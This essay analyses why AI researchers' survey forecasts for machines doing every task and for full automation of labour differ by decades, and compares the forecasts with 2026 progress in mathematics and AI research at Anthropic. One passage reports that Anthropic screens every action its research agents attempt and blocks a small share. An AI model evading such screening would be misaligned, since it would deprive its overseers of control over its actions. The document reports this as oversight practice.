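Even the current rate of software progress is uncertain. Epoch AI's 80% range runs from 2 to 50 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of 3 or 4 times, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds 16 to 60 times for developers matching what others have already achieved.

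A gap of 117 orders of magnitude can't be a real requirement for automating anyone's job, since the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms by common estimates. The figure is so large mainly because it assumes 69 years of growth at the current rate, which nobody can sustain. Training budgets can't outgrow the world economy, and *GATE* includes physical limits on the efficiency of chips and software and on how much computation the world can use. Epoch AI adds that some software improvements save more computation in larger training runs, so effective compute is hard to define far beyond the scales tried so far.

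Respondents gave dates, not amounts of computation, so the starting figure of 69 years doesn't measure difficulty either. Some of the delay they had in mind may have come from things other than computation, such as the time needed to build robots or test them on patients.

If the last jobs need eight orders of magnitude more effective compute than HLMI, the top of Davidson's range for his own gap, they would take 69 years longer to automate only if effective compute grew by about 31% a year. If they need four orders of magnitude more, it would have to grow by only 14% a year. Growth could become that slow once chips and budgets approach their limits. But by then, according to the HLMI forecast, machines would be doing every task better and more cheaply than people, including the design of chips and training methods. Difficulty can explain the whole gap only if such machines would do little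 to speed up the automation of the remaining jobs.

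## The view that respondents were thinking of adoption

A job that is very hard to automate would delay the automation of "every task" as much as that of "every occupation", so difficulty alone does not easily explain the gap between the two forecasts. Obstacles to adoption could explain it. A nurse has a contract, a licence and perhaps a union, and few people think of those when they read the word "task". Respondents who read "full automation of labor" (FAOL) may have pictured a world without paid work and estimated when it would arrive, even though the questionnaire told them to judge feasibility.

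Grace and colleagues themselves thought, from their experience testing questions, that some people might take FAOL to require adoption, contrary to its wording. They said so in their January 2024 preprint but gave no figures, and they left the suggestion out of the 2025 journal version.

The wording of the 2022 questionnaire gives some support to the view that respondents were thinking of adoption. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) "exists" by a given date, but that full automation of labor (FAOL) "will happen". The FAOL question also lacks the reminder to consider feasibility that accompanies the earlier questions about jobs. Respondents could also comment on how they had interpreted the questions. If many of them mentioned laws or unions, those comments would be the most direct evidence for this view.

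The write-in occupations are a less direct test because they can show only whether respondents were already thinking about adoption when they named a job. Someone who started thinking about adoption at the next question, on FAOL, would already have named a job for technical reasons.

### Slow adoption of working machines

In the simplest version of this view, respondents expected employers to take decades to replace people with machines that already worked. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a review for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil (2026) describes a group of researchers and economists who expect AI to take at least several decades to spread through the economy, as motor engines and the internet did. Firms have to redesign how they work, which is slow, and check what the machine produces. Even if the machine is right 99% of the time, they may have to check all of its output.

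The need for checking is partly a question of feasibility, since a machine that needs a person to check everything is not working unaided. Reorganisation, regulation and habit affect only adoption. They matter more for "full" automation than for ordinary adoption, because full automation requires every employer in every country to switch.

Occupations can survive the automation of much of their work. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two that seemed bound to disappear when computers arrived. Over about four decades, employment of accounting clerks fell by 32% while their wages rose by 39%. Employment of inventory clerks grew by 175% while their wages fell by 13%. But software took over only some of the tasks in each job, so neither case shows what happens when a machine can do all of them.

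If respondents were thinking of slow adoption, they should have named jobs protected by licences or cautious public employers, such as doctors, airline pilots, judges and teachers. Healthcare, the third-largest group of write-in answers, fits this explanation, but the two largest, computing and science, fit it badly. Programmers need no licence, and their employers are among the quickest to adopt AI. According to Tawil, top engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic say they have almost entirely automated their coding.

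### Jobs in which being human is part of the service

Some people want a human to do the job, however good the machine is. Churchgoers may want a priest who shares their faith, and defendants may want a human judge. Voters expect to elect a fellow citizen. Crowds watch sprinters even though cars are faster, and many parents would not leave a small child with a machine.

The questionnaire told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes from being human. For a priest, that leaves writing sermons, giving advice and running a parish, none of which seems likely to be the last task machines learn. So respondents who followed the instruction would have had little reason to name clergy. The instruction is harder to apply to boxers and actors, because it isn't clear what remains of their jobs when that advantage is ignored.

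We might expect respondents who ignored the instruction to say that such jobs will never be automated, but hardly any did so for FAOL. Each "never" counted as 100,000,000 years, so the mean of about 784,000 years in Adamczewski's tables allows only about three such answers, from fewer than 1% of those asked for a number of years. Others who ignored the instruction may have expected the preference for humans to fade over a few generations and answered 100 years, which would look the same as an answer from someone who thinks the work is difficult.

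If this version is right, respondents should have written in occupations such as clergy, counsellors, judges, politicians, childcare workers, actors and athletes. Of the job families that contain most of these occupations, only arts and sports made the top five, ranking fifth. Some relevant answers could have been counted in other families, since O*NET groups clinical psychologists with scientists, nurses with healthcare practitioners and legislators with managers.

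The published counts don't rule this version out. Law, social service (which includes clergy), personal care, education and healthcare support could each have received up to 39 answers without displacing a family from the top five. Together they would then have 195, more than the 168 for computing and science. But this would require all five to have just missed the top five, which is unlikely.

The public's list of jobs that should stay human is quite different from the researchers' list. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations (*Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, Harvard Business School AI Institute). Participants rated a sample of occupations twice, first for today's AI and then for AI that does the job better than people and at lower cost. The second description is close to ESPAI's definition of a fully automatable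 occupation.

In *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs*, participants rejected automation of clergy, childcare workers and therapists even when the machine was better and cheaper. They found it morally repugnant to automate about 12% of occupations, including funeral directors, athletes and artists. If the AI researchers had been thinking about what society would accept, their answers should have been closer to those of these participants. The two groups' answers overlap most clearly on athletes and artists.

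### Reluctance to picture machines in charge

"All occupations" includes chief executives, generals and prime ministers, so machines that held all of these jobs would be running companies and governments. People who think of AI as a tool under human control can easily imagine it driving a truck or removing an appendix, but they may resist the idea that it could hold every position of authority. They could avoid that conclusion by giving a very late date for full automation.

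The FAOL definition doesn't require anyone to hand over power. A machine could be capable of running a country better and more cheaply than a politician even if voters refused to let it. Respondents who gave a late date because they expected such a refusal were therefore forecasting adoption.

"Every task" should raise the same worry, since it includes deciding whether to go to war. But a task is usually something that one person gives to another, so a machine that does every task, unlike one that does every job, still seems to have a boss. This could explain why the reluctance affected only one of the questions, though it is a guess about what respondents were thinking, and nobody seems to have tested it.

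This version predicts that respondents would name executives, politicians, judges and military officers. Management, the fourth-largest group of answers, fits reasonably well, but its 49 answers equal only about 6% of the number of people who answered the FAOL question. Respondents could also have named executives because so much of an executive's work is unwritten and hard to learn from data.

The computing answers might fit this view too, if respondents thought that people would always have to build and supervise the machines. The published categories don't show whether they meant that or thought programming was hard.

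### Decades of unnecessary work

If the HLMI date is about feasibility and the FAOL date is about adoption, both can be right. Machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply from about 2047, but people would still hold some of those jobs until about 2116, a gap longer than a typical career.

Experts don't necessarily find this absurd, since the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected widespread employment to outlast rapid AI progress by decades.

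Comparative advantage could keep people employed even if machines were better at everything, but only in jobs that don't meet ESPAI's definition of fully automatable. If machines were scarce, firms would use them where they were most valuable and hire people for the rest. But they would hire people for those jobs only because, at the wages people would accept, people were cheaper than a scarce machine. For people to keep jobs that do meet the definition, employers or customers must have some reason to prefer them other than the cost and quality of the work.

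### Whether competition would end it sooner

Firms that pay more for worse work tend to lose customers. A machine can work around the clock and needs no health insurance, while top lawyers often charge more than $1,000 an hour, so firms have a large incentive to switch. Tawil reports a concern that businesses built around AI from the start could speed up layoffs elsewhere. These businesses don't have to reorganise, which may take an old firm years.

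Competition has quickly destroyed skilled occupations before. Autor and Thompson quote economic historians who found that factories wiped out the small workshops of handloom weavers "quite rapidly" after 1815.

The same pressure would apply to management. A company that automates everything except its chief executive still has to wait for a person to make decisions. A rival that also automates the chief executive can act faster, regardless of how its owners feel about having machines in charge.

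Electricity and computers are also poor guides to how long adoption would take after HLMI. They spread slowly partly because people had to redesign factories and offices around them. Machines that can do every task could do the redesigning too. This seriously weakens the idea that ordinary business friction would last 69 years.

Competition puts less pressure on employers to automate where the law keeps competitors out. If only a licensed doctor may prescribe a drug, a company with a better and cheaper machine can't take the doctor's patients. Courts, armies and most state schools face little competition. Tawil lists licensing rules, the need for human checks and a preference for people among the obstacles to full automation, and expects therapists and judges to be safe "for the immediate future". That is a much weaker claim than saying they will be safe until the next century. Keeping such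 rules would also harm patients more as machines improved, because patients would be paying more for worse care.

Liability is another reason to keep employing people. A surgeon who makes a fatal mistake can lose money, a licence or their freedom, and a machine can't be punished in the same way. Firms might therefore pay people to check a machine's work and take responsibility for it, and their wages would then depend more on bearing risk than on skill. But companies are already liable for faulty products and insure themselves against claims. If a machine made fewer mistakes than a surgeon, it should eventually be cheaper to insure.

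Liability could still delay *full* automation for a long time. If one doctor signed off on the work of a thousand machines, nearly all medical jobs would be gone, but someone who took FAOL to mean the end of human work would say it hadn't happened yet.

Demand for human contact is different, because competition would help preserve the jobs that depend on it. If enough customers will pay extra for a human therapist, clinics that employ one can survive. The Harvard survey suggests this demand is real but limited. Participants supported automating 30% of occupations with current AI and 58% if it were better and cheaper. Much of the resistance therefore seems to come from doubts about performance, which should fade as AI improves.

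That still leaves 42% of occupations without public support for automation. Participants objected to automating caring and religious work, but also the work of nuclear reactor operators, sports medicine physicians and bakers. Some of this opposition may be firm. In two studies reported in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who opposed it said they would not change their minds even if it proved beneficial.

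Survey answers are a weak guide to what people will pay for. Someone may want bakers to keep their jobs and still buy the cheaper loaf. The figures for single occupations are also rough, because the Harvard study collected only 23,570 ratings in total, or about 25 per occupation, according to its abstract, reprinted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026).

In a comment published by Metaculus, a forecaster points out that self-service restaurants have existed for a long time, yet the number of people working in food service has grown. One reason may well be that customers like being served by a person. But people may also eat out more than they used to, and self-service never replaced everything that cooks and waiters do.

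Even a lasting demand for human contact might not preserve paid jobs. An article in Scientific American suggests that AI could diagnose and advise, while friends and family provide the "human touch" for free. This is more plausible for therapists and carers than for judges, because a relative can't supply a judge's authority.

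## Testing the explanations against the surveys' own answers

The published answers allow a rough check of the rival explanations, which imply that the late dates should begin at different points in the questionnaire. If the phrase "full automation of labor" (FAOL) made respondents think of adoption, their dates should jump at that question and not before. If a few exceptionally hard jobs are responsible, the jump should come when respondents name one. If "every task" sounds easier than it is, even jobs asked about early in the sequence could get later dates than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

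### AI researchers and "every task"

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those tasks include AI research, so respondents asked when AI researchers could be replaced should have given a date no later than the separate group asked about HLMI. In 2016 they gave later dates for two of the three probabilities. AI Impacts found that the median for a 50% chance was 40 years for HLMI and 50 years for AI researchers. For a 10% chance, the medians were 15 years for HLMI and 25 years for AI researchers. For a 90% chance, both were 100 years.

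The mismatch is larger among respondents who were asked for probabilities at fixed years. Their median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 1% for AI researcher. At the last date on the form, they gave HLMI a 30% chance within 40 years and AI researcher a 10% chance even within 50 years.

AI researcher accounts for only 10 of the 50 years between HLMI and FAOL in the medians for a 50% chance, but for much more of the gap in the aggregate forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* breaks down the 2016 job forecasts by where respondents took their first degree. The forecast time until AI researcher is automated was 80 years among those who studied in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America. The overall figure probably lies in that range, and the forecast for HLMI was 45 years. If so, AI researcher accounts for at least about 35 years of the 77-year gap between HLMI and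 FAOL.

Respondents from Asia even expected the job of AI researcher to be automated later (in 109 years) than all occupations (in 104 years), which is impossible because that job is one of them. But only 97 people answered the question about full automation of labor (FAOL) in 2016, and about three in ten respondents had studied in Asia, so the 104-year figure comes from perhaps 30 people.

The order was the same in 2023. Respondents in 2016 had expected surgeons' work to be automated eight years before HLMI, the point at which machines can do everything, but the 2023 respondents expected it to be automated after HLMI, as they did AI researchers' work. These are two of the four jobs named on the chart that Grace and colleagues published.

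This result favors the wording explanation. Respondents gave their date for AI researcher before naming the other hard jobs, so those jobs can't have delayed it, and if AI research is hard to automate, that should delay the date for "every task" just as much. The adoption explanation also fits badly, because respondents had read the instruction to consider feasibility and had not yet reached the definition of FAOL, and because AI companies are among the employers least likely to refuse a machine that does AI research.

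It also narrows down which feature of the wording could be responsible. Respondents wrote in a hard job only after they had given a date for AI researcher, so writing one in can't explain the mismatch. The remaining candidates are the word "task", the missing clause about disruption, the three jobs that came before, and having to picture one real job. Respondents may also think their own work is unusually difficult, which would explain the result for AI researcher but not for surgeon.

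### The last job and all jobs

The 2016 medians were 100 years for the write-in occupation and 90 for FAOL, even though all jobs can't be automated before the last one is. But medians can't show whether any particular respondent gave contradictory answers.

Suppose five people give their write-in jobs 50, 90, 100, 150 and 200 years. The first four each repeat their number for FAOL, and the fifth skips that question. The median is then 100 years for the write-in jobs and 95 for FAOL, even though nobody gave inconsistent answers.

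If all five had answered both questions, a lower median for FAOL would prove that at least one of them gave an impossible pair of dates, but possibly only one. For example, if the third had answered 90 for FAOL and the others had repeated their earlier answers, the FAOL median would be 90 and four of the five would be consistent.

The conflict may not exist. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives the 2016 median for FAOL as 100 years, not 90. With that figure, FAOL and the write-in occupation have the same medians (50, 100 and 200 years) at all three probabilities.

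The closeness of the two dates is more informative than their order. If the phrase "full automation of labor" had made respondents start thinking about laws, unions and habits, they should have put it decades after the date they had just given for a very hard job. But the median date for full automation was no later than the median for that job. The two dates also moved together between 2022 and 2023, when both expected waits shortened by more than thirty years.

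That counts against one version of the adoption view, that the final question's name misled people. Respondents might still have been thinking about adoption when they gave a date for the write-in job, one question earlier, but they had a reminder not to in that question.

The match is also a slight problem for the difficulty view. Someone unsure which job will be last should give a later date for the automation of all jobs than for any single job, because the last of many uncertain events tends to come late. The median answers don't reflect this reasoning. Respondents seem to have assumed that the job they had just named would be the last.

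The 2016 medians were 40 years for HLMI, 50 for AI researcher and 100 for the hard job that respondents named themselves, so most of the gap appears when people name a hard job. The difficulty view predicts this, and so does the version of the wording view in which hard examples push people towards later dates. The two are difficult to separate because both assume that respondents believe some jobs are very hard to automate. They differ on whether people also had such jobs in mind when they estimated a date for HLMI.

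### What respondents expect after HLMI

AI Impacts also asked some respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and to estimate the chance that there will be machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years and within thirty years of HLMI. In the questionnaire, this means vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. The median answers in 2016 were 10% for two years and 50% for thirty. In 2023, according to AI Impacts, the medians among the 282 people who answered were 10% and 60%.

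If machines were vastly better than humans at all professions, every occupation would presumably be fully automatable, so this condition is stricter than FAOL. Yet the median respondent thought it more likely than not to hold within 30 years of HLMI. That is hard to reconcile with researchers expecting some jobs not to become fully automatable until 69 years after HLMI.

The 69 years is the gap between the 50% dates on two curves, not anyone's estimate of a wait, so the comparison needs some care. Suppose that after HLMI the chance of vastly better machines is the same every year and reaches 60% after 30 years. We can add this wait to the whole spread of HLMI forecasts. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, those forecasts reach 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. The 50% date for vastly better machines is then about 2085. FAOL should come no later than that, but the published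 forecast is 2116. On these assumptions, respondents' other answers are consistent with a gap of up to about 38 years, a little over half of the survey's 69.

This comparison depends heavily on the assumption of a constant yearly chance. If the remaining 40% stands for waits of several centuries, even 2116 is compatible with the answers. The 60% is also a median from a fairly small group, while the published dates come from averages. I therefore see strong tension here, but not proof of inconsistency.

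The difficulty view fits the answers worst, since people who expected the last professions to remain too hard for machines for two generations would be unlikely to have answered 60%. The adoption view is still consistent with them, because machines could be vastly better at every profession long before employers stop hiring people.

The result is mixed for the wording view. This question is about "all professions" but did not produce very late answers, so using a word for jobs can't by itself push dates back by seventy years. But the question did not list particular jobs, and respondents had to assume HLMI already existed, which may have made the rest look easy.

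The 19-year projection from respondents' reports of progress in their own research areas also points to an early date. Grace and colleagues note that the projection is, if anything, too long because it ignores acceleration. 60% of respondents had seen faster progress in the second half of their time in the area, and only 17% had seen faster progress in the first half.

The printed formula divides the years a respondent has worked in their area by the fraction of the distance covered in that time. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years. If the area covered a quarter of the distance in those five years, the formula gives 20 years, but that counts from when the respondent started, so only 15 remain. If the formula was applied exactly as printed, the remaining wait is therefore shorter than 19 years.

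Grace and colleagues argue that it would be surprising if most people expected machines to reach human level in their own area much earlier or later than across all tasks. This is only weak evidence for 2047 over 2116.

### How much the curve decides

In 2016, the median fixed-years answers for the probability of full automation of labor (FAOL) were 0% within 10 years, 0.01% within 20 and 3% within 50. If one person had given these three answers, the date when their forecast reaches 50% would depend almost entirely on the curve fitted to them.

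The table compares three standard curves for waiting times. Each one gives almost 0% at 10 years, 0.01% at 20 and 3% at 50, so all three are consistent with this respondent's answers.

| Curve | Chance within 100 years | Years until a 50% chance | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 90% | 82 | 2098 |
| Gamma (used for the published forecasts) | 45% | 105 | 2121 |
| Lognormal | 31% | 128 | 2144 |

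The same answers produce dates 46 years apart, and a tiny change in the answers can shift the date almost as much. If the person had given a probability of 0.1% instead of 0.01% at 20 years, the gamma curve would reach 50% after 148 years instead of 105. Few people can tell such small probabilities apart. The fitting method also barely distinguishes them, because it minimises squared errors in probability. An error of 0.09 percentage points therefore has almost no effect on the fit, even where it amounts to a factor of ten. Adamczewski criticises the method for this reason.

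All three curves also eventually reach 100%. A respondent who thinks it 60% likely that machines will never be able to do every job has no 50% date, but the software assigns one anyway, which makes the group's date earlier than it should be. Respondents given the other format could write "never", but in 2022 the analysts replaced that answer with the largest number anyone else gave.

Adamczewski refitted the 2023 answers with several other families of curves, including flexible ones that pass exactly through all three of a person's points, and the aggregate forecast barely changed. He writes that he doesn't fully understand why. One likely reason is that half the respondents stated their own dates for 50% and 90%, so their dates depend less on the curve.

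The FAOL date is unstable mainly because the average curve is flat. In Adamczewski's rerun, the curve reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 and 80% in 2843. I estimate from these points that a shift of one percentage point in average opinion moves the 50% date by four or five years for FAOL, but by only about one year for HLMI.

This helps explain why the FAOL date moved by 26 years and then by 48 between surveys, while the HLMI date moved by one year and then by 13. A shift of five or six points in average opinion would be enough to produce the first FAOL change, and with 97 responses in one survey and 202 in the other, a shift of that size could easily be due to chance. The second change is harder to attribute to chance, because the fixed-probabilities answers shifted by a statistically significant amount between 2022 and 2023.

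The curve is flat because respondents are divided. Adamczewski plotted the probability of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 from each respondent's fitted curve, and found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. Answers about HLMI are never so strongly split. Of those who gave a year for a 50% chance of FAOL, at least 15% put it 20 years away or less, and at least 15% put it 200 years away or more. The median answer for HLMI was 20 years.

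This might mean that some people read FAOL as another name for HLMI while others took it to mean something much more demanding. Or they might have understood the question the same way but disagreed about the hardest jobs. Confident people who disagree by decades will always produce two clusters of answers at some date in between, so I wouldn't read too much into the pattern.

Extrapolation can't be the origin of the gap, because the raw answers already show it. In 2016 the median chance within 20 years was a thousand times higher for HLMI than for FAOL (10% and 0.01%). By 2023 it was 15 times higher (30% and 2%), yet the distance between the 50% dates had shrunk only from 77 years to 69. Years are a poor measure of how far apart the two groups are. In 2047, when the HLMI forecast reaches 50%, the FAOL forecast is just under 20%, and that difference of about 30 points is probably a better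 measure of the gap. It favors none of the three views, but it looks less difficult for each of them to explain.

### Whether to pool the two questions

Adamczewski proposes combining the answers to the two questions instead of reporting two dates. Fewer people answered the FAOL question, so he resamples its answers to give both questions equal weight. He then takes the median of everyone's curves instead of the average. The result is a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. Individual forecasts vary widely, with the middle half ranging from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

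He mainly argues that the two questions are framings of the same question, because they should in principle get the same answer. He also worries that readers will pick whichever date suits them. He looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 results and found seven that reported at least one of the dates. Six of them gave only the HLMI date, which is the earlier one, one gave both, and none gave only the FAOL date.

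Adamczewski anticipates a version of the objection that people may have understood the two questions differently. He says a purist might prefer to call expert opinion undefined or unstable because it depends so much on how the question is asked. He replies that earlier analysts already pooled the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ a lot, and that anyone who rejects pooling answers to the two questions should reject the earlier pooling too.

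I don't find this reply fully convincing. The two answer formats are different ways of reporting a belief about an event with a single definition, whereas HLMI and FAOL have separate definitions and lead-in questions. The dates for AI researcher also suggest that many respondents didn't take "every task" to include every job.

The date also depends on giving the HLMI and FAOL answers equal weight. Weighting each respondent equally instead would more than double the influence of the HLMI answers relative to the FAOL answers and give an earlier date.

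The pooled forecast reaches an 80% chance in 2103, earlier than either separate forecast (2110 for HLMI and 2843 for FAOL), which is odd for a combination of the two. This happens because the pooled forecast uses medians instead of averages. A minority of respondents who give low probabilities can slow the average's rise towards 100%, but they don't hold down the median once most respondents give high probabilities. Adamczewski rates his confidence that medians are an improvement as "very low", and his confidence in pooling as "moderate". Neither change removes the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates, because the two median dates stay close to the published ones when he applies his preferred methods to each question separately.

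### Tests on the public data, and a better experiment

Grace and colleagues have released the anonymised answers, and Adamczewski has released his code, so anyone could run more precise tests than the published medians allow. Nobody seems to have published the comparisons below. In the most thorough reanalysis so far, Adamczewski examined how groups answered each question, but not how one person's answers to different questions relate to each other.

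The easiest test is to compare each person's FAOL date with the latest date that person gave for any single job. FAOL cannot come before the automation of a single job, so pairs in that order would show how carelessly people answered. Identical dates would confirm that many people simply reused a number. If many people put FAOL decades after their latest job date, even though the medians hardly differ, the adoption view would look much stronger than it does now.

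Sorting respondents by the job they wrote in would also help. If those who named priests or judges gave much later FAOL dates than those who named mathematicians or surgeons, that would suggest some respondents ignored the instruction about human advantages, and it would show how much of the late average comes from them.

The narrow tasks offer a way to check whether examples change what people mean by "every task". The software gave each respondent four tasks at random. If examples matter, people who saw house wiring and an unsolved problem in mathematics should predict a later date for HLMI than people who saw laundry and LEGO. This test only works for respondents who saw the tasks before the HLMI question, as some may have in 2023. In the 2022 wave the tasks came after it, so that wave should show no difference and could serve as a control.

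People on both routes may also have answered the question about machines vastly better than humans at all professions. If the software assigned that question independently of the route, roughly 80 of the 282 people who answered it in 2023 also gave a date for FAOL. If the difficulty view is right, those who gave late dates should expect slow progress after HLMI. If they expect fast progress but still answer 100 years for FAOL, they either expect HLMI itself to come late or mean something else by full automation. A sample of 80 would reveal only a strong pattern.

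Asking the same people both questions would be more informative than any of this. The closest survey so far was run in late 2019 and contacted respondents from the 2016 survey as well as new researchers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports its result, a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Anyone who gave a date for FAOL in 2016 and for human-level machine intelligence in 2019 would have answered both questions, but three years apart. The 2019 definition was also looser, since it covered "every or almost every task".

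A proper experiment would randomise which question comes first and ask people to explain any difference between their two dates. If the gap comes from careless reading, most people should close it once they see the definitions together, and the date they change would show which published forecast to distrust. If they interpret "task" more narrowly, they should keep the gap and say that a job is more than its tasks. If they are thinking of adoption, they should mention customers, laws or employers.

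Respondents who believe in a difficulty tail are the most interesting case, because seeing both questions should make them move their HLMI dates later rather than their FAOL dates earlier. But people who see two similar questions side by side may give matching answers just to look consistent, so some respondents should get the second question much later in the survey, with no way to return to the first.

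## How the forecasts for particular jobs have held up

By the end of 2026, AI had done some of the work that respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) expected it to automate last, while progress on the jobs they expected it to automate first seemed slower. Only the forecast about mathematics is clearly settled. Respondents forecast what machines would be able to do, but most evidence about the other jobs concerns what companies use machines for. That evidence can understate or overstate what machines can do, because a firm may keep people whom a machine could replace, or launch an "autonomous" service that still needs a lot of human help.

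### Mathematics

Of all the tasks in the 2023 survey, solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, had the longest forecast wait, at 27 years. The median forecast in the December 2024 wave was no earlier, at about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, in September 2026, less than two years after that survey. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. He adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

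In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Alpöge had written it in Lean, a system that checks by computer whether each step follows from earlier ones. People still had to confirm that the theorem in the code was the one Riemann proposed. The Lean community did so within a day and announced "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

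The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a joint effort between Alpöge and Claude. Alpöge began with an easier setting, then guided the work towards one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). Even if the Riemann hypothesis is left out so as to count only AI's own solutions, the other problems still make the survey date more than two decades too late.

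This doesn't mean AI can do all of a mathematician's job, which includes helping other people understand why something is true. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code with no paper to explain them. AI may be able to write such explanations too, but producing a correct proof doesn't show that it can.

Todd's own forecast shows how an informed person could be so wrong. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027, partly because he expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. Many ESPAI respondents may have assumed the same.

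Mathematics also has an advantage over much other research because a computer can check a proof step by step. If research is hard to automate because feedback is slow, success in mathematics is weak evidence about fields where an experiment takes months.

### How much AI research AI does

The 2023 aggregate forecast was that AI researchers would not be fully automated until after 2053. Leading AI companies are a good place to test this forecast because they get the newest systems first and have strong reasons to use them, so they should automate work soon after AI becomes able to do it.

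In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, according to the Reuters story *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, published by KSL. It collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work. But it did not work fully autonomously in any part that Anthropic measured, so the job was not yet fully automated in ESPAI's sense.

The lack of full autonomy may partly reflect caution. Anthropic screens every action its research agents try to take, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. A company worried about what its agents might do could keep people in charge of work the agents could finish alone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also warns that the figures would probably shift if companies agreed to slow down.

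The share of code that AI writes is harder to interpret. In reports on the same Anthropic paper, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts Claude's share at 80%, while The Decoder puts it at more than 90%. The figure depends on which code one counts, such as whether one includes single-use scripts. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* raises this problem and a more basic one, that nobody knows how to convert a share of code into a gain in engineers' speed.

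Other measures of output have similar problems. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that the company's Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic thinks the true gain is a bit lower.

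AI also seems to have progressed faster than respondents expected on one of ESPAI's narrow tasks, replicating a machine learning paper. In 2023 they thought AI would need 12 years to have an even chance of doing this. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems could reproduce the results in one benchmark about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had saturated it. The benchmark may be easier than the survey's task, so this doesn't prove that the forecast was wrong.

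### METR's evidence of faster progress

If AI is taking over AI research, progress in AI should speed up. The evaluation group METR investigated this for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not surprise the investigators. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. Scores on it were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

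METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change. It tentatively guesses that AI's own contribution accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress requires a larger speedup in researchers' own work. Suppose better methods normally supply a share s of the growth in effective compute, and growth in computation stays the same. To double total growth, researchers must improve methods 1 + 1/s times as fast. That is 3 times if s is one half and 2.5 times if s is two thirds, which matches Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3.

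Researchers also need computation for their experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the rate at which they improve methods is proportional to

√(labor × computation for experiments).

A company needs 3² = 9 times as much labor to triple that rate with the same computation. Cotra gets a range of about 4 to 9 times after allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's part in it. She then raises the figure to around 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times.

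The result depends heavily on the square root. If labor mattered more, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the rate would take slightly less than five times as much labor. Staff estimates are also a weak check. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey on model use gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions.

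AI can speed up a job tenfold without making it fully automatable. If AI did nine tenths of a researcher's work instantly but couldn't help with the rest, the researcher would finish ten times as fast but would still have to do the last tenth. We can't tell from the speedup alone whether AI will be able to do that part next year or in 2050.

### A forecast of 2027

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The threshold is close to ESPAI's definition of a fully automatable job, but the AI must beat a higher standard of human work.

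In August 2026, the most bullish member of the group gave only a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues used several methods, each of which gives a date.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in staff's own estimates of AI's help | mid-2028 |
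| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much each gain in AI capability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, assuming AI now speeds up progress 1.7 times | February 2027 |

Some of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues thought AI lacked research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. The first method therefore assumes steady improvement in the skill that doubters consider the obstacle.

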